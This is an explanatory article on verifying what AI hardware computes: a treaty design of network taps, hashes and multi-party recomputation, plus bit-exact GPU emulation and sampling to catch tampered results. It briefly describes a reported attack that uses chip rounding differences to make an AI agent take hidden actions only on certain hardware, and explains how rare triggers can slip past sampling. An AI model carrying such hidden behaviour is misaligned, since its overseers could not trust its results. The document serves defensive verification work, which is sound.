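Someone who wants to go beyond searching for odd messages can check whether every byte that left the cluster should have been there. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this for a future treaty between rivals such as the United States and China. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this design, a foreign inspector wants to know what a data center's owner is computing, and the owner wants to keep models and customer data secret. It works like this:

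1. An optical splitter copies the traffic on each monitored cable. A network tap, which is a small device with fixed circuits and ideally no software, computes hashes of the copy.
2. The tap sends the inspector only the hashes. A second splitter gives the owner the same stream, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The owner stores the traffic itself, or keeps what is needed to reproduce it, and records which job produced it.
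4. Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random and sends the choice over a one-way link to an isolated room in the data center.
5. The owner supplies the matching data to at least three computers in that room. The owner trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
6. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, a very short result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

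Repeating an AI computation takes a fast accelerator, which is too complex for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya therefore splits each computer in two. A small, simple device holds the recorded answer and compares it with the accelerator's result. The accelerator receives only the inputs, so malicious code on it can't just copy the recorded answer.

Each side relies on its own small device, so the two sides never have to agree that a particular chip is safe. They only need to jointly inspect parts that contain no logic, such as one-way links, enclosures and splitters. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya avoids shared chips because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review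 that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

The design is still a working draft. One of the filtering devices it calls for doesn't exist yet in the form a treaty would need, and the two sides would have to agree on how to tell cheating from a random hardware error. Training is harder to monitor than serving a model to customers because servers in a training run exchange far more data, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample very fast internal links.

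An owner who distrusts Nvidia could use a simpler version without the hashes, the third-party computer and most of the one-way links, because the owner doesn't need to hide its data from itself. The owner would still need taps that Nvidia didn't make, a recorder, a small comparison device and some computers to repeat the work. If the recorded traffic matches an independent recomputation bit for bit, its contents can't be hiding stolen data, though the timing of messages could still carry some. This can't stop a kill switch, but it can expose leaks and altered results without anyone reading the firmware.

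The owner has to repeat the work on hardware from another vendor. A second Nvidia GPU might contain the same trigger and would then make the same mistake on the same inputs, just as fast16 was meant to corrupt every machine in a facility. Withholding the recorded answer doesn't help, because the inputs alone set off the mistake.

### Whether another vendor's chip would catch the change

Two chips that work perfectly can give different answers to the same matrix multiplication, because computers round after each step and different chips add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting from the right, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

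The size of these differences depends heavily on the number format. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in models that turn text into lists of numbers. With 32-bit numbers, results from Intel-style and Arm processors differed by about 0.0000002. With 16-bit numbers on a GPU, changing only how many texts the model processed together changed the results by about 0.0001. With one 8-bit method, the other texts in the batch could change a result by up to 0.03.

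Differences also build up as data passes through a large model. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran a seven-billion-parameter model on A100 GPUs with two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software, and the model's internal values differed by 1% to 5%. An owner who compared such values between an Nvidia chip and an AMD chip would have to accept differences of a few percent, and a vendor could hide a small change within them. Checking one multiplication at a time allows a much tighter limit because differences can't build up.

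The owner can also average the differences across many samples instead of judging each sample separately. Random rounding errors mostly cancel out, but a consistent shift in one direction remains. If the typical rounding difference is *σ*, the average of *n* independent samples varies by only about *σ*/√*n*. A constant shift of *σ*/20 would be undetectable in one sample, but with 3,600 samples it would be three times the remaining noise. The two vendors' ordinary rounding may also differ in one direction, so the owner first has to measure the normal average difference on a wide range of harmless inputs.

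A tiny difference can still matter if it changes a decision. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the security company CertiK used rounding differences between chips to make an AI agent take hidden actions only on certain hardware. A comparison that ignores small differences could miss such an attack.

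Cankaya found a way to avoid tolerances altogether. He wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces a Nvidia GPU's calculations exactly, including every rounding error. It has to imitate three things:

- the order in which the GPU's matrix circuits add numbers, and where they cut off extra digits
- the GPU's approximations of functions such as exponentials, which Cankaya recorded by trying every possible 32-bit input
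- the compute kernel that cuBLAS chooses for each size of matrix, which he listed with one of Nvidia's own tools

The emulator matched one of the two main parts of a four-billion-parameter model bit for bit on four types of Nvidia GPU. For the other part, a comparison of 71 million values found no differences. Because the predictions are exact, any mismatch needs an explanation, and a vendor could not pass off tampering as rounding error. The check can run on an AMD or Intel processor, so it does not depend on the GPU maker's hardware. The emulator treats Nvidia's normal behavior as correct, because Cankaya built it to match measurements of Nvidia chips. It would therefore miss an error that every chip always makes, but it would expose one that appears only under a rare condition if a sample includes that condition.

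The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare triggers. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 text sequences would give a 96% chance of catching at least one false result if 0.1% of results were false. With the overhead of emulation, that would take roughly 30 server processors a day for a large model. But if the chip altered only one result in a million, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. The owner should add samples from cases where a trigger seems more likely or more damaging, such as unusual matrix sizes and moments when training suddenly gets worse.

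Cankaya tested only inference, running a finished model. Training also works backward through the model to adjust its weights, and some kernels for this step add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Repeating such a step on the same GPU can give a different answer, so an exact comparison is impossible. Kernels with a fixed order exist, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek already uses them in training. An owner who wants to check a training run has to choose fixed-order kernels before the run starts, record the software versions and batch sizes, and save enough intermediate states to repeat individual steps. Someone would also have to extend the emulator to training.
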